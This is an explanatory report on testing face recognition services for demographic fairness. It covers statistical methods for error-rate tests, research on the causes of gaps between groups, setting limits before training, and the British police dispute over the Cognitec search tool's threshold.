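When a test measures false matches by comparing everyone with everyone else, the comparisons are not independent, because each person appears in many pairs. Among 245 people, each one belongs to 244 pairs, so someone with a common kind of face may cause several false matches. If no two pairs may share a person, 245 people form only 122 pairs, and 122 comparisons without an error show only that the FMR is below about 2.5 per cent. Using all 29,890 possible pairs gives a more precise result than that, but a less precise one than the same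 number of independent pairs would.

Bootstrapping estimates the uncertainty in an error rate without assuming that results from the same person are independent. The tester draws people at random from the test group, returning each one before the next draw, until the new sample has as many people as the original. Some people appear more than once and others not at all. The tester includes all of each person's results, or a random selection of them, calculates the error rate, and repeats the process at least 1,000 times. The spread of these error rates shows how much the rate depends on who took part.

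Suppose 100 people take ten selfies each, and 20 of the 1,000 comparisons fail. If 20 people failed once each, bootstrapping by person gives an 80 per cent upper bound of about 2.3 per cent on the failure rate. If two people failed all ten times, the bound is about 3 per cent. Bootstrapping by comparison would give about 2.4 per cent in both cases, and would not show that all the failures in the second case came from two people.

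For false accepts, the FIDO Alliance draws people first, then the stored faces of others to compare them with, then each person's transactions. It simulated a test in which 245 people made five transactions each, and compared every transaction with the 244 other people. This gives 245 × 5 × 244 = 298,900 comparisons. A product with a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would produce about 30 errors. To show that its rate is below that, it has to produce fewer:

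| Confidence | Most errors allowed | Measured rate with that many errors |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 27 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 80% | 23 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 95% | 17 | 1 in 18,000 |

The alliance uses the middle row. Its simulation scattered the errors randomly across the comparisons. If a real product's errors cluster on a few people, the bootstrap gives a wider spread, so the product has to stay below 23.

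### Proving the 25 per cent margin

NIST's 25 per cent rule requires much larger tests than a ceiling does. Suppose the overall FNMR is 0.6 per cent, which makes the limit for each group 0.75 per cent, and the older women's true rate is also 0.6 per cent. The bank wants a group with that true rate to pass the test 80 per cent of the time, and a group exactly at the limit to pass only 5 per cent of the time.

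A measured rate varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) / n). The distance between the true rate p and the limit L therefore has to cover 1.645 standard deviations calculated at the limit, for the 5 per cent risk, plus 0.842 calculated at the true rate, for the 80 per cent chance. Solving for n gives

n = (1.645 × √(L(1 − L)) + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (L − p)²

With L = 0.0075 and p = 0.006, the test needs about 19,000 independent mated comparisons for each group. For an FMR of 1 in 10,000 against a limit of 1.25 in 10,000, it needs about 1.15 million non-mated comparisons.

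Although the two numbers differ by a factor of 60, both tests would produce about 115 errors. The number of errors limits what a test can show, so rarer errors take more comparisons. This has an awkward consequence for the 25 per cent rule. A group that gets exactly average service always has a rate at 80 per cent of its limit, however accurate the service is. A more accurate service makes fewer errors, so the bank needs a larger test to prove that it treats the group equally. With a ceiling, the test shrinks instead:

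| True FNMR, the same in every group | Mated comparisons per group to prove the 25% margin | Mated comparisons per group to prove an FNMR below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 19,000 | 3,300 |
| 0.3% | 38,000 | 900 |
| 0.1% | 115,000 | 470 |

Repeated attempts reduce the number of people needed, but only up to a point. At a correlation of 0.2, the bank would need about 5,300 people in the group with ten selfies each to match 19,000 independent comparisons. Even with unlimited selfies from each person, it would need at least 3,800 people. Schuckers, Purnapatra and colleagues chose correlations from 0.05 to 0.45 for their simulations, to cover the values found in earlier biometric data. Over that range, the bank would need between 2,800 and 9,600 people with ten selfies each.

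Testing the false match half of the rule takes at least about 1,500 people, who form 1.15 million pairs. This half appears to need fewer people than the other, but because its pairs share people, the bank would have to bootstrap the results to find out how many more than 1,500 it needs.

### Which side has to prove its case

The 25 per cent rule, as Temoshok and colleagues word it, compares measured rates and gives no minimum number of people or confidence level. Taken literally, many fair services would fail it. Suppose a group's true FNMR is 0.6 per cent, the same as everyone else's, and the bank tests 1,000 independent comparisons. The measured rate would exceed the 0.75 per cent limit by chance about a quarter of the time. If the bank tested 18 such groups, an equally accurate service would pass for all 18 about once in 200 tests.

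The bank can allow for chance in two opposite ways. It can fail a service only if the test proves that a group's rate is above the limit, or pass it only if the test proves that every group's rate is below the limit. The table compares the two rules for one group and a limit of 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence and one comparison per person:

| People tested | Errors allowed if the bank must prove failure | Chance that a bad service (2%) passes | Errors allowed if the supplier must prove success | Chance that a good service (0.5%) passes |
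|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 61% | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 15% | 4 | 44% |
| 3,000 | 39 | 0.2% | 20 | 92% |

If the bank must prove that the service fails to meet a limit, the people in the group carry the risk of a small test. The supplier then benefits from testing as few volunteers as possible, since a service that refuses people twice as often as the limit allows will usually pass with 300. If the supplier must prove that the service meets the limit, the supplier carries that risk and has a reason to pay for more volunteers. The bank should require this proof from the supplier for any limit that protects customers.

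*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* used the rule that requires proof of failure. It tested five products on 3,991 people and called a product inequitable only if some group's false negative rate was outside a margin for chance. The best product refused 10.5 per cent of genuine people, and its margin was 4.5 percentage points, so it could refuse 15 per cent of one group, over 40 per cent more than average, without being called inequitable. Less precise measurement widened the margin and so allowed larger differences between groups. For another product, with an average of 14.3 per cent, the margin was 7.9 points, so a group's rate could reach 22 per cent.

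The darkest of the study's three skin tone bands had only 576 people. One product's rate for this band was above its margin. Three others had rates close to the upper edge, which the researchers did not count as inequitable. The same people tried all five products, so these four results are not independent, but they suggest a real difference that the test was too small to prove. The researchers acknowledged that small groups widen the margin and proposed balancing the groups better in future.

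Reports often describe such results as "no statistically significant difference", which means only that chance could plausibly explain the difference. Suppose a service refuses 1 of 60 men and 4 of 60 women. The women's rate is four times the men's, but if the service treated both alike, five refusals would split at least this unevenly about 36 per cent of the time. The difference is not significant, but it doesn't follow that the service treats women and men equally. To show that, the tester has to choose the largest acceptable difference and prove that the real one is smaller.

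The FIDO Alliance's optional ceiling of 6 per cent for each group also guards mainly against false alarms. The alliance chose it so that chance would seldom make a small group look different, but does not say how often a product with a real problem would pass. If 50 people made ten transactions each, the correlation was 0.2, and the laboratory simply compared the measured rate with the ceiling, a group with a true rate of 8 per cent would pass about one time in six.

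ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires testers to state in their test plan the acceptable chance of finding a difference that does not exist, and of missing one that does. A buyer who reads the plan can see which of the two risks the supplier tried harder to avoid.

### Testing many groups at once

The chance of a false alarm rises with every group in the test. If the bank looks for a significant gap in each of 18 independent groups, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60 per cent.

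Schuckers, Purnapatra and colleagues offer two ways to control this. The first is a single test of whether all groups have the same FNMR. It calculates the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, and uses bootstrapping to find how large that ratio can get by chance. It can show that some group differs from the rest, but not which one, and it is hard to explain to people without statistical training.

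The second method produces one margin of error for all the groups. The tester repeatedly resamples the people (a bootstrap) and records the largest chance deviation in any group each time. The tester then sets the margin so that this largest deviation seldom exceeds it. A group counts as different if its measured rate differs from the overall rate by more than this margin. The study of five identity products used a later version of this method. *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates* (Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to people who belong to several groups at once, such as a sex, an age band and a race.

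They simulated a service with an FNMR of 2.5 per cent in every group. People made ten attempts each, with a correlation of 0.2, and belonged to 13 overlapping groups. The table gives the margins that chance exceeded in 5 per cent of resamples, as a difference and as a ratio:

| People in the whole test | Margin as a difference | Margin as a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.1 percentage points | 308 times |
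| 800 | 2.1 percentage points | 3.6 times |
| 1,200 | 1.6 percentage points | 2.6 times |

With 1,200 people, the method would flag a group only if its rate were at least about 2.6 times the average, while NIST's limit is 1.25 times. The ratio for 400 people is enormous because some groups had almost no errors, and a ratio to a rate near zero means very little.

The choice of margin can also change whether a group passes on the same data. Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues applied their methods to police photographs of 13,160 people, using an open-source model. The FNMR was 3.47 per cent for people aged 17 to 30. With 90 per cent confidence, the range of ordinary variation for all seven groups together ran up to 3.48 per cent, so the young adults were just inside it. The range for the three age bands alone ended at 3.19 per cent, which put them outside. The researchers want the margin chosen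 in advance because a tester who saw the results first could pick either answer.

Correcting for many groups in this way protects the supplier, because it widens the margin and lets larger gaps pass. The bank does not need that correction if the supplier must prove that the service meets the limit in every group. A service that breaks the limit for even one group then has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, however many groups the bank tests. But each extra group makes it harder for a good service to pass. A service with an 80 per cent chance of passing in each of 18 independent groups has only a 2 per cent chance of passing in all of them.

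The bank can compensate with a larger test. Suppose it sets a ceiling of 1 per cent on the FNMR for each of 12 groups, made up of two sexes, three age bands, three skin-tone bands and four regions of origin. It expects a true rate of 0.5 per cent and wants a service with that rate to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. Each group then needs a pass chance of about 98 per cent. That takes about 3,900 independent comparisons, or 1,100 people with ten selfies each at a correlation of 0.2. Every volunteer counts towards one group of each kind, so the four regions determine the total. If the regions are equal in size, the test needs about 4,300 people. For a service with a true rate of 0.25 per cent, fewer than 2,000 would be enough.

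If the bank also set a limit for each of the 18 combinations of sex, age and skin tone, it would need about 23,000 volunteers to test the service with a true rate of 0.5 per cent. Few banks would pay for that, which is a strong reason to set limits for only a few combinations.

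## Why the gaps arise and what must be settled before training

When a test shows that a service fails for some group, the supplier must know the cause before choosing a remedy. Researchers have studied the training photographs, the lighting, people's hair and make-up, and the design of the network as possible causes. A supplier can correct some of these in an afternoon, but others only by retraining the network.

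### Too few people in the training data

Most developers train on web photographs of celebrities, the majority of whom are men and the majority of whom are white. A network trained on few women has few examples from which to learn to tell women apart, so training on equal numbers of people from each group seems the obvious remedy.

To test this, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained a network 42 times, using two photo collections, three training methods and seven mixtures of men and women. Five of the mixtures contained the same number of people and pictures. The table shows the FNMR of those five for the most accurate combination of method and collection, on police photographs of white people at an FMR of 1 in 100,000:

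| Women in the training data | FNMR, men | FNMR, women |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 75% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 9.1% | 2.3% |

Training on no women at all was plainly harmful, and going from none to half cut the women's errors by half. But with equal numbers, women still had more than three times the men's FNMR. The gap was smallest with 75 per cent women, mainly because the men's rate almost doubled while the women's hardly moved. A developer who chose the mixture by the gap alone would make the service worse for men and do almost nothing for women. (The paper's abstract says that a mostly male mixture gives the smallest gap, but its tables and conclusion show a mostly female one.)

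Balance helped more in another part of the study, where removing men from the training data until the numbers were equal improved accuracy for both sexes in all eight comparisons that used the simplest training method. With the best method, it lowered accuracy for both in six of eight, probably because the network had fewer pictures to learn from. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) reports a similar test with two balanced collections, in which the women's mated and non-mated scores still lay closer together than the men's. This makes errors more likely at any threshold.

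Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues trained models on 89 mixtures of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, each with 5,000 people (*Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, 2021). With equal shares, accuracy ranged from 71.7 per cent for African faces to 80.7 per cent for Caucasian ones, a gap of 9.0 points. With 30 per cent African faces, the gap was 7.6 points and average accuracy stayed at 74.8 per cent. With 28 per cent, the gap was 9.1 points, so part of the improvement at 30 per cent was probably chance. These models were also far weaker than commercial ones.

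Counting people is not enough, because a collection can hold equal numbers from each group and still have less useful pictures of one group. In the same study, a model trained only on Asian faces got 71.8 per cent of Asian pairs right, compared with 75.0 per cent for a model trained only on African faces. The face filled more of the frame in the Asian training pictures than in the test pictures, which may have hurt the model trained on them.

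The newest comparison also gave mixed results. In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on a balanced collection and on a larger unbalanced one. On Balanced Faces in the Wild, the balanced collection gave slightly better accuracy and a more even spread of false matches across groups, with a Gini coefficient of 0.44 against 0.82. On Racial Faces in the Wild, both collections gave a coefficient of 0.64, and the unbalanced one gave better accuracy. The tie is weak evidence of equal fairness, because the coefficients for that test move in steps of about 0.06, as they would if only eleven false matches were spread over the four groups.

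These experiments support collecting images of enough people from every group the service will serve, but they give little evidence that equal numbers produce equal error rates.

### Light on the face

A photograph that is too dark or too bright loses detail. Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured the brightness of facial skin in 127,319 American police photographs taken under consistent indoor lighting. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), it averaged 139 for African American men, 144 for African American women, 188 for white men and 191 for white women. Most of the under-exposed photographs were of African Americans, and most of the over-exposed ones were of white people.

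Poor exposure causes false matches as well as false non-matches, since two strangers look more alike when both faces have lost their detail. The researchers set each algorithm's threshold to give white men an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and then split the non-mated pairs by brightness:

| Pairs of strangers | ArcFace model, FMR | Commercial algorithm, FMR |
|---|---|---|
| White men, normal exposure | 1 in 10,400 | 1 in 10,400 |
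| White men, both strongly over-exposed | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 6,000 |
| African American women, normal exposure | 1 in 306 | 1 in 3,800 |
| African American women, both under-exposed | 1 in 205 | 1 in 2,950 |

Under-exposure raised the false match rate for African American women by 30 to 50 per cent. The rate differed between algorithms by a factor of 12, even in normally exposed pictures. Better lighting would therefore help, but most of the gap in false matches would remain.

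Lighting seems to matter more for mated scores. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) examined pictures of women in the same police collection. White women had lower mated scores than African American women, and in about a fifth of the White women's pictures at least a quarter of the facial skin was almost pure white. Keeping only pairs of pictures with nearly identical brightness shrank the distance between the two groups' score curves by up to 47 per cent. Keeping only pairs in which the brightness was well spread across the face shrank it by up to 58 per cent. Average scores rose for both groups.

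This result comes from selecting the best existing photographs rather than testing a better camera, and the chosen pictures may have been better in other ways too. Still, it gives the bank a reason to have its app check the brightness of the face, rather than the whole picture, before accepting a selfie. Wu and colleagues likewise recommend adjusting the light for each person instead of using one setting for everybody.

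### Hair, make-up and face shape

Women's higher false non-match rates may arise partly because less of their face is visible in pictures. Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, used software to separate face pixels from hair, clothes and background. Women's pictures contained fewer face pixels because hair more often covered their ears and cheeks and their faces are smaller on average.

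Without changing the algorithms, the researchers then blacked out the parts of every picture that women's photographs rarely show, and paired each woman's picture with a man's that had nearly the same visible area. On police photographs of white people and of African Americans, the women's FNMR fell to the men's level or slightly below it. On web photographs of Asian celebrities, the gap narrowed but did not close. Matching the two sexes on make-up as well improved the women's results further.

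Women's false match rate (FMR) mostly stayed higher than men's. To explain this, the researchers grouped the templates of different people by similarity, and women's templates merged into groups sooner than men's. They concluded that women's faces are inherently more alike, but the experiment cannot establish that because the templates come from the same networks that make the errors. A network that separates women poorly would give the same result even if women's faces varied as much as men's.

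For a bank, hair is the easiest of these causes to act on. The app can ask people to move hair away from their faces, but not to change a hairstyle or head covering they wear for religious reasons.

### What the training rewards

Developers usually choose the network design that makes the fewest errors overall, then try to even out the results afterwards. Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, tested whether this order makes sense. They trained 29 designs with various settings, 355 runs in all, on collections with equal numbers of men and women. For each test picture, they counted how many pictures of other people the network placed closer to it than a picture of the same person. They measured the gap as the difference between the average counts for men and women.

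Designs that made fewer errors did not reliably have smaller gaps. Among the reasonably accurate models, the correlation between error and gap was only 0.11 on one collection and 0.29 on the other. The researchers then used a program to search for a design and settings that kept both error and gap low. On the larger collection it found a network with an error of 3.66 per cent and a gap of 0.23, against 3.56 per cent and 0.27 for the best existing design. They also tried three standard remedies on that existing design: deliberately mislabelling some training pictures of the better-served sex, using different training margins for the two sexes, and removing information about sex from the templates. Each remedy increased both the error and the gap.

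The search narrowed the gap only slightly there, and these networks were weak by current standards. The network it found got 96.6 per cent of pairs right on Labeled Faces in the Wild, while ordinary models trained on more people exceed 99.5 per cent. Dooley and colleagues also measured whether the closest match was the right person, not the rate of false matches at a shared threshold, so their result does not show that a new design would meet the bank's limits.

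Linghu and colleagues changed the training goal instead. ArcFace training pulls each picture towards an average template for its person and pushes it away from other people's averages. But a live service compares pictures with one another, and its false matches come from the few strangers who look most alike. They therefore added a second goal that pushes each picture away from the ten most similar pictures of strangers in the same ethnic group. This requires ethnic labels during training, but not once the service is running.

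| Test | Network | Gini coefficient for false matches, ordinary training | With the added goal | Genuine pairs matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced Faces in the Wild | Smaller | 0.44 | 0.42 | 76.6% → 77.4% |
| Balanced Faces in the Wild | Larger | 0.64 | 0.34 | 78.0% → 79.9% |
| VGGFace2 | Smaller | 0.79 | 0.77 | 87.0% → 87.2% |
| VGGFace2 | Larger | 0.87 | 0.80 | 87.9% → 88.0% |

The method did not reduce accuracy in these tests, and training took less than 1 per cent longer. But apart from one row the gains in equality are small, and a coefficient of 0.80 still means that a few groups receive most of the false matches. Another method in the comparison, MixFairFace, evened out false non-matches best, but with it the smaller network matched only 73.4 per cent of genuine pairs on IJB-C at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, compared with 90.9 per cent without it.

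The study also shows that the choice of measure can change which network appears fairer. Many researchers report how much accuracy varies between groups when each group has its own best threshold. The larger ArcFace network was fairer than the smaller one by that measure on Racial Faces in the Wild, but less fair on all three tests by the Gini coefficient at one shared threshold. A developer who optimised the first measure could spend weeks training a model that failed the bank's limits, which apply at a single threshold.

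### Correcting the scores afterwards

A supplier can also change how the service compares templates without changing the network. In *DenseFace*, Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026) observe that a network packs the templates of some groups more closely together, so pairs of strangers within those groups get higher scores. Their method compares each new face with a reference set of 54,000 people, balanced by race and sex, and finds the 128 most similar. If those 128 lie close together, the face is in a crowded region, and the method lowers its scores. It needs no label for the person in the picture.

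They tested four open models on Racial Faces in the Wild, using every possible pair of pictures, about 50 million non-mated pairs per group. They set the threshold so that Caucasian faces had an FMR of 1 in 1,000. These are the other groups' rates as multiples of the Caucasian rate, for two of the models:

| Group | CosFace, ordinary scores | CosFace, corrected | AdaFace, ordinary scores | AdaFace, corrected |
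|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 8.8 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Asian | 7.7 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Indian | 6.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

The AdaFace model matched 99.59 per cent of genuine pairs at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 before and after the correction. A faster version of the method estimates the crowding with a small extra network and adds less than 2 per cent to comparison time.

This is the strongest recent evidence that a supplier can shrink gaps in false matches without retraining, but the result depends heavily on the settings. With 64 neighbours instead of 128, the CosFace model's rates for the other three groups fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 times the Caucasian rate, and with 1,024 they were 3 to 5 times the Caucasian rate. The researchers chose 128 using the same test they reported results on. On a second test, one model's rate for Asian faces was still 3.1 times the Caucasian rate after the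 correction. The bank's FMR limit is also ten times stricter than the one they used, and a shift in scores produces larger ratios at stricter thresholds.

NIST's 25 per cent rule is a harder test of these results. If the four groups count equally, the worst group's FMR was about 1.5 times the overall rate for all four models before the correction and between 1.24 and 1.35 times afterwards, so only one model would pass, by a narrow margin.

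### What is hard to undo

A threshold is a number in a settings file, and the bank can change it in a minute. The choices that shape the scores are much harder to change:

| Decision | What changing it later involves |
|---|---|
| Which people to recruit for training | Finding and photographing new people, then training again |
| Which people to hold out for testing | Recruiting new people, because the network cannot unlearn a face |
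| What the training rewards | Training again, perhaps after labelling the whole collection |
| What guidance the camera gives | New test pictures, because the old ones no longer resemble real use |

After the network is retrained, the bank also has to recompute every customer's template from a stored photograph, because templates from two different networks are not comparable. If it has deleted the photographs to protect privacy, customers have to register again.

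Planning recruitment involves choosing how many pictures to take of each person as well as how many people to recruit from each group. Gwilliam and colleagues started with ten pictures each of 2,500 people per race, then added 12,500 pictures of one race. In all but one comparison, adding five pictures of each existing person of that race improved accuracy more than adding ten pictures each of 1,250 new people. A supplier that learns this after taking its pictures has to call its volunteers back. The result comes from a small collection and may not hold for millions of people, but a supplier can check it on its own data before recruiting.

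The supplier also has to set aside the test volunteers before training. If it trains on everyone it has recruited, the bank will have nobody from the hardest-to-find groups left to test the service on.

The supplier can postpone the threshold, but not the limits that the threshold must satisfy. Suppose it finishes training and gets these invented results for older women:

| Threshold | FMR | FNMR |
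|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 in 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.53 | 1.7 in 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 0.56 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.6% |

The bank's limits are an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and an FNMR of 1 per cent, and no threshold meets both. If the bank wrote these limits down before training, the supplier knows it has to improve the scores. Otherwise, somebody will propose looser limits of 2 in 10,000 and 1.2 per cent, which the service already meets at a threshold of 0.53. By then the money is spent and the launch date is close, so few people in the room will want to argue, and the applicants who bear the extra errors will not be there.

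A bank that buys a finished service can't influence the training, but it should still fix its limits before it compares suppliers. Otherwise it will treat the best service on offer as the standard, even if that service performs poorly for some group.

### Setting limits without knowing what is possible

An engineer could object that nobody knows before training which error rates a model can reach. A limit that is too strict could stop a useful service, and one that is too loose would give the developer no reason to improve the service. The industry's record supports this worry. The Federation of American Scientists looked at eight companies that had submitted several versions of their software to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had narrowed the gaps in false matches by region, sex and age, Sensetime's gaps had widened, and the other companies had mixed results. The chief scientist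 of one leading company told the federation that it finds differences of about 1.5 times between racial groups in practice, far below NIST's figures.

The objection is right about feasibility, but the bank sets its limits according to the harm that errors do to the bank and its applicants, and that harm does not depend on what a model can do. If no model can meet the limits, the bank should not launch the service in that form, and it is much cheaper to learn this before training than after.

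The bank can get an early answer from a pilot, in which it tests an existing model, such as an open one or the supplier's current version, on volunteers who will not be in the sealed test. With 400 people from each region of origin, it gets 79,800 pairs of strangers per region. A model at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 8 false matches in each region. If it produces 40 in one region, it has a serious problem there, but the pilot is too small to prove that a region with 8 meets the limit.

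The pilot can also suggest a cause. If a group's false non-matches disappear when the bank counts only well-lit selfies, better camera guidance may be enough. If they remain, the bank should check whether hair covers more of the face or whether the identity photographs are older. If strangers in one group score too high even in sharp, well-lit pictures, the supplier needs more training data from that group, a different training goal or a correction to the scores. The supplier can try the correction first, on the practice set, because it does not require retraining.

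The bank can treat its limits as provisional until the pilot ends, but it should set a date before the main training starts when they become final. The pilot may justify a stricter limit as well as a looser one. If the existing model already has an FNMR of 0.4 per cent in every group, a limit of 1 per cent would allow the new model to have an FNMR more than twice as high.

The limits may still need to change later, for example if fraud rises or the bank opens in another country. For each change, the bank should record the old limit, the new one, the reason, the person who approved it and which test results that person had seen. An entry might read: "We raised the FNMR limit for people over 65 from 1 to 1.5 per cent. The pilot model reached 1.4 per cent, mainly because of old passport photographs. Staff will call refused applicants within ten minutes. The change was approved before training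 and before anyone opened the sealed test."

That entry records that the bank relaxed the limit because the technology fell short, and lists what older applicants get in return. A reader can disagree with the decision but can see that the bank did not adjust the limit to fit a failed test. If the bank changes a limit after seeing the final results, it should record the change and test the service against the new limit, using volunteers whose images the service has not processed before.

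## The British police search tool and the dispute over its threshold

In 2024, British police chiefs raised the threshold of a national face search tool because a test had found large gaps in error rates between demographic groups. A month later they lowered it again because officers were getting fewer leads. They had no written error limit for judging either setting. The public learned of both decisions only in December 2025, when journalists reported them.

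The tool searches the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Officers run about 25,000 searches a month with pictures from security cameras, phones, doorbells and social media, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The Home Office bought the search algorithm from the company Cognitec and commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test it.

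### The test of the Cognitec algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The 401 volunteers came from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. Their pictures included custody-style portraits, photographs from phones and ordinary cameras, and selfies. The laboratory searched for the volunteers in a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs, with about 30,000 of each sex in each of three ethnic groups. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's portrait in the gallery and 3,914 without it.

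The table shows how often the software returned the right person when that person was in the gallery, and its false positive identification rate (FPIR) when the person was not:

| Threshold | Right person returned | FPIR, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0% |
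| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the error rate for Black people was about 140 times the rate for white people. The exact ratio is unreliable because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, which happens when only one person in a group has any errors. But chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. The error rate also varied with age. It was 0.1 per cent for people over 41 and between 2.2 and 5.2 per cent for the younger groups.

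At 0.90 the software produced no false positives, but it missed 13.1 per cent of Black people, 8.7 per cent of white people and 2.1 per cent of Asian people who were in the gallery. It missed 17 per cent of Black men. With this algorithm, raising the threshold replaced unequal false positive rates with unequal miss rates. A false positive can make an innocent person in the database a suspect, while a miss may leave a crime unsolved.

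In the test, the volunteers' faces were large, sharp and mostly turned towards the camera, whereas police often have only a still from a security camera. The test gallery was about 1 per cent of the size of the real one, while NIST's rules for opening accounts require a test gallery at least 90 per cent of the size. If the software compares a face separately with every photograph, an FPIR of 0.2 per cent against 180,000 photographs could rise to as much as 19 per cent against 19 million.

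Police also search for more people from some groups than from others. The laboratory estimated which strangers would come first in the results at a threshold of 0.70 if searches followed the pattern of arrests. Asian men make up about 7 per cent of those arrests but would be 27 per cent of the strangers returned first. White men make up about 69 per cent of the arrests but would be 29 per cent of the strangers. This estimate uses the balanced test gallery, whereas the real database probably holds far more white men, which would raise their share of the strangers returned.

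### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey's investigation based on police documents. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men.

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. At 25,000 searches a month, that is about 3,500 searches with a result instead of about 14,000. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit". The council acknowledged in its documents that the change greatly reduced the bias, but also described a significant loss of "operational effectiveness". It reversed the decision the following month.

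The forces' concern was reasonable, because a possible match is only a lead, and an officer with no other leads may prefer a list with a small chance of containing the offender to no list at all. But the figures that Wilding and Boffey report count every search that returned somebody, whether or not it was the right person. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut false positives by more than 90 per cent and the rate of correct results by only 1.6 percentage points. If police pictures were as good as the volunteers', most of the lists lost at the higher threshold would have contained only the wrong people. Poor pictures lower the scores of correct matches, so the police probably lost more genuine identifications than the laboratory result suggests. To find out how many, they would have had to test both thresholds on past searches where they already knew the right answer.

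The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use, but the Home Office had written that at the police setting the software returned the right person in over 99 per cent of the test searches. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower achieve that, and at those thresholds the FPIR for Black women is at least 9.9 per cent. The Home Office said the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances", but those circumstances appear to include the setting that police were using.

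Later figures are consistent with this. CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, cites the police inspectorate as reporting 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74 per cent of which returned at least one possible match. That share is much closer to the 56 per cent before the change than to the 14 per cent after it.

### Trained reviewers as the safeguard

The Home Office's main defence is that people check every result. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer then reviews the match, and both must look for other evidence before anybody acts. The Home Office said these safeguards had always been in place, and the police reissued the training and guidance.

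Review can reduce the number of innocent people who come under suspicion, but it does not necessarily reduce the relative gap between groups. If reviewers reject nine in ten wrong faces from every group, the rate at a threshold of 0.80 falls from 9.9 to about 1 per cent for Black women and from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent for white women, so the ratio between them does not change. The laboratory excluded review from its test, so its results do not show how well review works. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal had already declined to accept officers' review as a substitute for checking the software.

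In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported on how officers use these searches, after the Home Office requested an inspection. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of the findings. Some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence rather than evidence. Some acted without making enough other enquiries, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. Users also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

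As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to documents Wilding and Boffey obtained. This is weak reassurance because the inspectors also found that police do not always record their use of the tool, as CaraComp reports. The number of people police questioned after a false match is also unknown.

### What the regulator knew

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias more than a year after police chiefs did, and only about a week before the Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing", since her office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police about such systems,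 and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, asked the government to consider how regulators would receive such research promptly in future.

The ICO was also auditing individual forces. Essex Police had paused its live face recognition cameras before its audit because it had found possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In August the regulator called on police to follow its recommendations, according to Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026).

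### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, one of the companies whose false positives varied little between groups in NIST's 2019 tests. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same 401 volunteers and the same numbers of searches. Idemia uses a different score scale, on which the lowest score for a mated pair was 3,981 and the highest for a non-mated pair was 3,051. Any threshold between those scores therefore gave no errors of either kind in any group.

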